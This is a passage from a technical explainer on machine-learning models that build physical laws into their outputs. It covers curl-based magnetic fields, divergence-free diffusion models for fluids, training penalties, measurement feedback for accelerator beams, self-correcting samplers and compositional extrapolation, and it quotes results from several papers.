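$$B = \nabla \times A = \left(\partial_y A_z - \partial_z A_y,\ \ \partial_z A_x - \partial_x A_z,\ \ \partial_x A_y - \partial_y A_x\right)$$

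The divergence of the field is the $x$-derivative of the first component plus the $y$-derivative of the second plus the $z$-derivative of the third:

$$\partial_x\partial_y A_z - \partial_x\partial_z A_y + \partial_y\partial_z A_x - \partial_y\partial_x A_z + \partial_z\partial_x A_y - \partial_z\partial_y A_x = 0$$

The order of differentiation doesn't matter, so the two terms with $A_z$ cancel, and so do the pairs with $A_y$ and $A_x$. This holds for any smooth $A$, whether or not it is correct. For example, $A = (0, 0, xy^2)$ gives $B = (2xy, -y^2, 0)$, whose divergence is $2y - 2y = 0$. A network that outputs $A$ therefore gives a $B$ with zero divergence, even if its weights are random.

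In *Physics-constrained 3D Convolutional Neural Networks for Electrodynamics*, Scheinker and Pokharel (2023) built this into a network for electron beams. The network takes the electric current in a box of 128 × 128 × 128 cells that moves with the beam, and returns $A$. A fixed layer then calculates the curl from differences between neighbouring cells. Each component of $A$ depends only on the same component of the current, and the relationship is the same for all three, so one small network can handle them all.

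Three networks learned the field $B$ from the first 75 of 100 snapshots of a simulated beam that a magnet was squeezing. One had a built-in curl, one output $B$ directly, and one output $B$ directly with a penalty on its divergence. On the last 25 snapshots, the network with the built-in curl had the smallest errors in both the field and its divergence. The penalised network lost accuracy at the first snapshot after the training data. The network with the built-in curl still had a little divergence because of the grid, mostly at the edge of the beam, where the density drops to zero from one cell to the next.

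A harder test used two unfamiliar beam shapes. For three parallel beams, the predicted fields agreed well with the true ones. For a hollow tube of electrons, the predicted field pointed the right way, but its strength was badly off. The results are shown only as pictures, without error values, so it is hard to judge how far off the strength was.

This constraint still allows the magnetic field to have the wrong strength, since doubling $A$ doubles $B$ everywhere and leaves its divergence at zero. The same network also calculates the electric field from potentials, which guarantees a second of Maxwell's four equations. The network has to learn the other two from examples, and those determine the strength of the fields because they connect them to the charges and currents that cause them.

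### Removing the forbidden part of a flow

The velocity of an incompressible fluid obeys the same law, and the Leray projection can correct a network's output to satisfy it. Any flow in a periodic box is a sum of waves, and the flow is incompressible when the fluid velocity in each wave is perpendicular to the direction in which the wave varies. The projection subtracts the part of the velocity parallel to that direction. For example, if a wave varies along (0.6, 0.8) and its velocity is (1, 0), the projection subtracts 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48) and leaves (0.64, −0.48).

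Let $v$ be the output, $Pv$ its projection and $u$ the true flow. The removed part is perpendicular to everything that remains, so Pythagoras' theorem gives

$$\lVert v - u\rVert^2 = \lVert v - Pv\rVert^2 + \lVert Pv - u\rVert^2$$

Projecting a finished output therefore never moves it further from the truth, because the projection removes the first term on the right and leaves the second unchanged.

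*Divergence-Free Diffusion Models for Incompressible Fluid Flows* (Genuist, Savin and colleagues, January 2026) compares several places to apply the projection. The diffusion models, trained on ten simulated flows of 100 frames each, predict the next frame of a two-dimensional turbulent flow from the current one. The strictest version projects both the noise and the denoiser's output, so that the whole diffusion process stays among incompressible flows.

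The table gives the average error as a percentage of the size of the true flow. The rollout ran for 150 frames. The crossed waves are two sine waves, nearly twice as strong as the training flows. The last column is for a regular grid of vortices with random fine-scale noise added.

| Where the constraint acts | Divergence of the field exactly zero | Rollout | Crossed waves | Vortex grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
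| Nowhere | no | 9.1% | 24.2% | 24.5% |
| Penalty in training | no | 10.7% | 29.8% | 13.4% |
| Each frame, before the next prediction | no | 8.2% | 25.2% | 19.7% |
| Gradually, during sampling | yes | 8.0% | 25.6% | 27.0% |
| Denoiser's output | yes | 10.0% | 30.4% | 23.3% |
| Noise and denoiser's output | yes | 9.2% | 22.0% | 17.7% |

Close to the training data, the strictest version was the most accurate and the only one without small ripples where the flow curves sharply. During the rollout its error grew faster than the others', and on average it did no better than the model without any constraint. Its flows were also about 3% too weak. Genuist and colleagues suggest that this happens because a rollout drifts away from the training data and a strictly constrained model has less freedom to adapt. The data are too noisy to settle this, because the spread around each rollout average is 6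 to 8 percentage points, several times the gaps between methods.

On the unfamiliar flows, the three methods that guarantee zero divergence still had errors between 18% and 30%. On the vortex grid, the penalised model had the lowest error, although its outputs are not exactly divergence-free, and gradual projection had the highest, although its outputs are. The paper's text describes gradual projection as close to the best there, but its table of errors contradicts this. By Pythagoras' theorem, a single orthogonal projection cannot increase the error when the true flow is divergence-free. Gradual projection can still do worse than no constraint because it changes the states that later sampling steps and later frames start from.

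### Penalties in training and guidance in sampling

Many laws have no convenient equivalent of the curl or the projection. For those, modelers usually use a soft constraint. They substitute the output into the equation it should satisfy and add the size of the remainder, called the residual, to the training loss.

The denoising and residual terms of the loss can conflict. Scheinker and Pokharel point out that the easiest way to get a field without divergence is to make it constant. Near the right answer the conflict is milder but can still stall training. Suppose the step that would improve denoising fastest is (1, 0) and the step that would improve the residual fastest is (−1, 2). Their sum is (0, 2), which does nothing for denoising.

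Amorós-Trepat, Medrano-Navarro and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding diffusion models to reconstruct flow fields from sparse data*, adapted a method that avoids such conflicts. It removes from each step the part that lies along the other, rescales the results to equal length and adds them. In the example this gives a step in the direction (0.53, 0.85), which improves both. They then measured how far the residual of generated flows was from that of real simulation data:

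| Training | Two-dimensional flow | Three-dimensional flow |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.27 | 1.03 |
| Penalty, rescaled to match the denoising loss | 0.99 | 1.08 |
| Conflict-free steps, original method | 1.24 | 1.01 |
| Conflict-free steps, adapted method | 0.68 | 0.80 |

The simpler penalty helped in two dimensions but had no effect in three, so the method of balancing the losses mattered as much as having a penalty.

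The same team used guidance to rebuild a whole flow from measurements at 5% of its points. At every sampling step, they blended the measured values into the estimate of the clean flow around each sensor, strongly at first and then gradually less. In two dimensions, the typical error was 0.13, compared with 0.18 for an earlier diffusion method and 0.79 for a network trained to fill the gaps in a single pass.

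In three dimensions, the single-pass network had a lower typical error than guided diffusion (0.13 against 0.17), and its residual was closer to that of real data. But its flows were blurry, and a flow can score well on a physical law partly because it is too smooth to violate it. The error in how energy is distributed between large and small eddies was 0.64 for the single-pass network and 0.09 for guided diffusion.

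Holmberg, Zaitsev and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic and probabilistic neural surrogates of global hybrid-Vlasov simulations*, trained networks, one of them generative, to forecast the charged gas around the Earth in place of a simulator. In the last stage of training, they added a penalty on the divergence of the magnetic field. A moderate penalty lowered the divergence and left the error in the field unchanged. When they made the penalty on the non-generative network 100 times stronger, the divergence fell well below the simulator's, but the error in the field rose.

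A network can't really follow this law more closely than the simulator, which keeps the divergence at zero to the computer's precision on its own grid. The saved output contains averages over grid cells, and computing the divergence from those averages gives a small nonzero value. Holmberg and colleagues conclude that a score below that value shouldn't count as better physics.

None of these tests used conditions outside those in training. Amorós-Trepat and colleagues tested on other snapshots of the same kinds of simulation, and Holmberg and colleagues forecast the last minute of the simulated runs they trained on.

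Penalties can be expected to fail further outside the training data because, like the rest of the loss, they act only through the weights and only at the inputs used in training. Nothing enforces them elsewhere. Genuist and colleagues found such a failure. Their score measures the field's divergence relative to the strength of the flow's variations, with 0 meaning no divergence. In the rollout, the penalty lowered the score from 0.0081 to 0.0052. On the crossed waves, the penalised model scored 0.0165, about 60% worse than the 0.0102 of the model trained without the penalty. On the vortex grid, the penalty helped again.

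Another drawback of penalising the estimate of the clean example is that, for some laws, the best estimate breaks the law. Suppose every real example lies on a circle of radius 1, and a noisy state could equally well have come from (1, 0) or (−1, 0). The best estimate is the average, (0, 0), which is not on the circle, so the penalty pushes the denoiser away from it. Zero divergence doesn't cause this conflict, because the average of two incompressible flows is incompressible. Equations that contain products of the unknowns, such as the equations of fluid motion, generally do.

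### Valid outputs in the wrong place

A constraint narrows the set of possible outputs but doesn't pick out the right one. For example, consider a strip of ten cells with one unit of charge, all in cell 3. A network that puts the whole unit in cell 7 conserves the total charge exactly, but its squared error is 2. A network that puts half a unit in cell 3 and nothing elsewhere loses half the charge, but its squared error is only 0.25. A rule that requires conservation would accept the first output and reject the second.

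A physical constraint can still leave much of the output undetermined. Conservation of total charge is one equation, so it fixes one number out of ten here, and one out of about two million on a 128 × 128 × 128 grid. Zero divergence is much stronger and fixes half of the numbers that describe a two-dimensional flow, but on Genuist and colleagues' 256 × 256 grid the network still has to get about 65,000 numbers right. Laws that fixed all of them would amount to solving the full equations from a known starting state, which is the work people train these networks to avoid.

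A valid wrong answer is arguably still safer than an invalid one, because the software that uses it next usually assumes that the law holds. If a magnetic field has nonzero divergence, a program that tracks electrons through it calculates forces that no real magnet could exert. Giacomini and Huerta's optimiser could repair badly wrong plates because all the plates' densities were valid. Scheinker and Pokharel make a similar case for their hollow beam, which they call a "non-catastrophic failure", but they left the most relevant test, tracking particles through the predicted fields, to later work.

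The objection to constraints is that a wrong answer is harder to notice when it is physically valid. In Scheinker's beam systems, a wrong beam can be detected if its five widths conflict, but not if they match. The unconstrained flow model had a divergence score of 0.0081 in the rollout, 0.0102 on the crossed waves and 0.0263 on the vortex grid, with errors of 9%, 24% and 25%. An engineer without access to the true flow could have seen the score rise, though only slightly on the crossed waves. The strictest model's score was 0 in all three cases, while its error rose from 9% in the rollout to 22% on the crossed waves and 18% on the vortex grid.

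The projection may be able to give the user both a valid flow and a number that rises when the raw output gets worse. It discards $v - Pv$, the part of the output that breaks the law, and recording the size of that part first would take almost no computation. None of these studies tried this, and it would not work for a network that predicts $A$, because its raw output has no part that breaks the law. Building in the law seems worthwhile to me when somebody checks the output against independent data, but not when the law was the only check, because building it in removes that check.

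### Feedback from live measurements

Measurements can supply information that constraints lack about which valid output is the true one. Accelerator engineers can measure some properties of a beam while the machine runs, and since 2021 Scheinker and others have used these measurements to correct a generator without retraining it.

Engineers can use the feedback search described earlier with any generator whose latent code is short enough to search. They must also be able to calculate, from the generator's output, a quantity they can measure without stopping the machine. In *Adaptive Latent Space Tuning for Non-Stationary Distributions*, the generator learned from 210,000 simulated beams. Its encoder compressed a picture of the incoming beam and five machine settings into 100 numbers, and its decoder produced the 15 views of the outgoing beam.

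During operation nobody can measure the incoming beam, so the search started from the average training input. It then tuned the 100 numbers to match the view over $z$ and $E$, the position along the beam and the energy. The researchers simulated 1,000 cases outside the training range and showed the results for two of them. Two unmeasured views also came out very close to the truth in the case closer to the training data, but worse in the case further away. The paper gives no error figures, so the results show that the method can work but not how often it does.

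Two beams can match in the view over $z$ and $E$ and still differ in width. The decoder then supplies the width that went with that length in the training beams, even if a faulty magnet has since widened the real beam.

A small mismatch in the measured quantity can also hide a large error in an unmeasured one. Suppose the measured quantity is $z_1 + 0.01z_2$ and an unmeasured one is $5z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are two numbers in the code. If the instrument is accurate to 0.02, the search can't distinguish between values of $z_2$ that differ by 2, and the unmeasured quantity can be off by 10. Measuring a second view would fix both problems, but engineers usually can't measure the most helpful views while the machine is running.

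### Training on the sampler's own mistakes

In *Let It Go or Learn to Self-Correct* (September 2026), Drozdova, Nguyen and Fleuret studied how early sampling mistakes survive in puzzles such as Sudoku, where a program can check every output. Their model represents each cell as nine numbers, with a 1 for the digit in the cell and 0 for the others. Under ordinary sampling, only 31% of the boards it completed from 21 given digits were valid. Most cells looked like proper digits, but the digits conflicted with each other.

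A standard sampling step moves the state toward the denoiser's clean estimate but keeps part of the old state. If a cell started to become a 5 too early, some of that 5 stays in the input to the next call even after the estimate has changed. Drozdova and colleagues' sampler discards the old state and adds fresh noise to the clean estimate at the next noise level. With the same weights, 95% of the boards were valid, so the denoiser had learned the rules quite well and the standard sampler had been introducing errors.

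This remedy suits puzzles better than images, where the leftover can contain detail that the clean estimate lacks. The researchers don't recommend the sampler for general use.

Their other remedy, self-correction, changes the training:

1. Add noise to a valid board and let the network estimate the clean board. The estimate often contains clashes.
2. Add a smaller amount of noise to that faulty estimate.
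3. Train the network to recover the original valid board from the result.

The method keeps the ordinary denoising loss, with a small weight. Training this way raised the share of valid boards from 31% to 87% with the standard sampler. Training on chains of several faulty estimates worked no better than training on a single faulty estimate.

A formula in the paper helps explain why ordinary training isn't enough. It measures, in nats, how different a noised faulty board is from a noised valid one. In the earlier notation for diffusion models, each cell with a wrong digit contributes $a_t/(1-a_t)$. When the noise is heavy and $a_t = 0.1$, that is 0.11, so a wrong digit is barely detectable. At $a_t = 0.9$ it is 9. A late state with ten wrong digits is therefore very different from any input in ordinary training, but self-correction trains the network on such states. The calculation assumes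 that the network keeps making the same faulty estimate for a while, which is only roughly true.

One experiment tests extrapolation more directly. A model was trained on networks of 12 points to infer which points are connected. The standard sampler succeeded in 80% of cases with 12 points and 67% with 18. A sampler with a tuned amount of fresh noise, which fades out before the end, raised these rates to 94% and 89%, again without retraining. The sampler can therefore cause part of what looks like a failure to extrapolate. Drozdova and colleagues describe self-correction as only a partial answer to the mismatch between training and sampling.

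### Models that build in how the data arise

A more ambitious approach is to work out when the training data determine an unseen combination. *Structural Extrapolated Data Generation* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a peacock eating ice cream. The training set contains peacocks and animals eating ice cream, but no peacock eating ice cream.

An ordinary conditional generator treats the request as the cause of the features in the image. Both parts of this request affect the beak, and the training data contain no beak for the pair, so the model has no basis for generating one. Zhang and colleagues reverse the direction, so that an image's features determine whether "peacock" applies and, separately, whether "eating ice cream" applies. A third part of their model determines which combinations entered the training set.

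If the two descriptions depend on entirely different features, the training data determine the distribution of the new combination. A red triangle, for example, can take its colour from the red squares and its outline from the blue triangles. Sethi and colleagues' small models still failed on many such combinations, because ordinary training doesn't force a network to keep colour and outline separate.

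If the descriptions share a feature, the data no longer settle the matter. Let $x_2$ be the shared feature, here the size of the beak. In the new combination, the probability of each size is proportional to

$$\frac{p(x_2 \mid \text{peacock})\; p(x_2 \mid \text{eating ice cream})}{p(x_2)}$$

Training images supply both factors in the formula's numerator. The denominator is the share of each beak size among all animals, including kinds missing from the training set. Suppose 90% of peacocks and 50% of ice-cream eaters have small beaks. With the same training images, the formula gives 90% of ice-cream-eating peacocks small beaks if half of all animals have them, but only 50% if 90% of all animals do.

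Zhang and colleagues prove two weaker results for this situation. If some beak size occurs with each description separately, one can construct at least one valid example of the new combination. If cases missing from the training set are also rare in the world, the share of each size in the training set is close enough to $p(x_2)$ to give the whole distribution approximately. Nobody can check that assumption from the training set, because it concerns cases the set leaves out.

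This formula has the same structure as the one for combining a couch and a painting in a room. It has the same risk that Soiffer and colleagues found there, because a network may estimate the factors badly for beak sizes that are rare among peacocks or among ice-cream eaters.
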